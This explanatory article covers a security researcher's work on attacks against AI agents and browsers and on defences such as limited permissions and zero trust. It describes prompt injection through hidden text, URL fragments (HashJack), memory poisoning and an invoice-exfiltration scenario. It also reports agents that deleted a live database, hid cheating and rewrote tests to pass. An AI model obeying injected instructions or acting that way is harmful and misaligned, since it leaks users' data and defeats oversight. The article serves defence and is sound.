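An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Maor gave a talk titled "AI Agents – The Next Target for Threat Actors" (Cato Networks, 2025) at a London trade show on 12 March 2025, six days before Cato announced the Immersive World result.

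The main attack he describes is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the AI into material it will process. An LLM receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page or document both as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In episode 22 of *Cato CTRL Masterclass*, Maor, Attiya and Bamberger discussed how attackers could use prompt injection to make agents delete files or send out data. The demonstrations listed in Cato Networks' *Living off the AI* included instructions in a white font, which a person would not notice on a white page.

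Prompt injection resembles the HTML injection that Maor studied at Trusteer, since both exploit a difference between what a person sees and what the computer processes. HTML injection showed a bank customer one payee while the bank received another, and prompt injection gives an agent an extra instruction through a document that looks ordinary to a person. A banking Trojan had to infect the victim's computer first, whereas a prompt injection can arrive in an email or on a public web page.

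Maor and his colleague Tal Darsan were due to discuss agents alongside other attack techniques at the RSA Conference on 24 March 2026. Attackers "live off the land" when they use programs already on a victim's computer, which attract less attention than new malware. They can also "live off the cloud", by using online services that the victim trusts, and now off the AI. According to the session description from Cato Networks (2026), these techniques are no longer separate, and the speakers would use real investigations to show how attackers combine them.

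Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. An attacker sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to copy the customer list to an account at the company's usual file-sharing service. If the agent follows them, the theft involves a legitimate agent and a legitimate service, with no malware for antivirus software to detect.

A week after the conference, Maor applied the same reasoning to AI browsers, which can summarise pages, fill in forms or make purchases for the user. In SC Media's *5 ways to effectively manage AI browsers*, he described prompt injection through web pages and two other attacks. One of these, HashJack, which he credited to Cato's research team, hides instructions in the fragment of a web address, the part after the # sign. If the AI assistant receives the full address, it may act on the hidden text. The link can lead to a genuine, uncompromised site, and because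 browsers normally do not send the fragment to the website, the site's own defences cannot detect it.

The other attack corrupts an assistant's memory. Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations, so an attacker who plants a false one can affect later sessions without attacking the user again.

### Advice to companies

Maor advised companies not to ban AI browsers. He argued that the productivity gains were undeniable and that a ban might not work, because 59 percent of employees already used AI tools without approval. That figure suggests that some employees would break a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban would have no effect. A company could also keep AI browsers away from payroll or customer records while allowing them elsewhere, which is close to what Maor recommended in practice.

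His five steps were to set a policy on which tasks an assistant may do, adopt controls suited to these threats, limit the assistant's permissions, watch for unusual activity, and have people check its recommendations. Limiting permissions is the most dependable, because an assistant with no access to the payroll can't leak it, however an attacker words the instructions. Monitoring works only if someone recognises the attack, and human checks become less careful when an assistant produces hundreds of recommendations a day.

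Maor (2026) gave a fuller account of the problem in *AI Agents*, a post of 25 February 2026, arguing that companies should manage agents like employees. Before "hiring" an agent, a company should check the underlying model and its training data, define what the agent must never do, and give it only the access it needs. While the agent works, the company should log its behaviour, review its access and make a named person responsible for it. When the agent is no longer needed, the company should cancel its credentials, as it would for an employee who leaves.

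The last point is probably the most useful, because it takes little effort and is easy to forget. An abandoned agent whose passwords still work gives attackers a way in, and Maor warned that auditors may find it harder to spot than a former employee's account. A named owner also gives the company someone to answer for the agent's decisions, since Maor said that "the model did it" won't satisfy a regulator or a board.

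The comparison with employees has limits, though. A customer usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so the background check may amount to trusting the vendor. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution may deter an employee, but an agent has no obvious reason to fear either. A company can, however, test an agent on thousands of tasks before giving it real work, which would be impractical with a job applicant. Maor wrote that it was a mistake to pretend agents are "just software", but they are still software, and companies should take advantage of that when testing them.

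In Masterclass episode 24, Maor discussed AI agents that cause damage without an attacker. The description of Cato Networks' *Why do AI agents fail so spectacularly?* mentions one that deleted a company's live database to reach its goal and another that learned to hide its cheating. Maor attributed such failures partly to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its goal without doing what its makers intended. For instance, an agent told to make a failing software test pass might rewrite the test.

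The episode also distinguishes soft guardrails from hard ones. A soft guardrail is typically an instruction to the agent, such as "do not delete anything". The agent may fail to follow it, or an attacker may override it with a prompt injection. A hard guardrail is a limit outside the model, such as a database account without delete permission. It works even when the agent misinterprets its task.

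Maor recommended applying zero trust to agents in an SC Media article of 8 September 2026. Zero trust is a security approach that checks every user, device or program at each access and grants each only the rights it needs. The article's summary on SC Media's contributor page presents it as an answer to the "blast radius" problem, meaning how much damage one agent can do if it goes wrong. A company can use zero trust without knowing in advance whether an agent will fail through an attack, a misunderstanding or reward hacking, though the approach does not make the agent more reliable.

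### Cato's interest in AI security

Cato sells products for the problems Maor describes. It bought Aim Security in 2025 and used its technology to build Cato AI Security, which covers employees' use of AI, companies' own AI applications, and AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI is breaking the old security model, forcing SASE to evolve* (2026) reported on the product in an interview segment that Cato sponsored. It appeared on 27 March 2026, four days before Maor's article on AI browsers. *Cato Networks launches agentic threat prevention* (Dubie, 2026) reports that in August Cato introduced a service that uses AI agents to predict an attacker's next steps and block them.

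Cato's marketing also overlaps with Maor's advice. In July 2026, two months before Maor's article on zero trust, a product marketing manager at Cato published a post on the same theme (Hussain, 2026). Hussain advised companies to start with a single agent and map its data access, tools and approval points.

Even so, much of the advice is useful without Cato's products. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, name its owner and cancel its old passwords with the systems it already has. Anthropic also recommended zero trust for agents in May 2026, though it sells AI models and so has an interest in persuading companies that they can use agents safely. Cato's commercial interest is more of a concern in its claims about the size of the threat, such as the "fundamental shift" it announced based on one test.

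When Maor has touched on the wider risks of AI, he has mainly discussed safeguards. Before the London talk in March 2025, he called for a balance between making AI accessible and protecting it from misuse, and said that human oversight "remains crucial". In the February 2026 post, he remarked on how a company would answer regulators but did not propose new rules.
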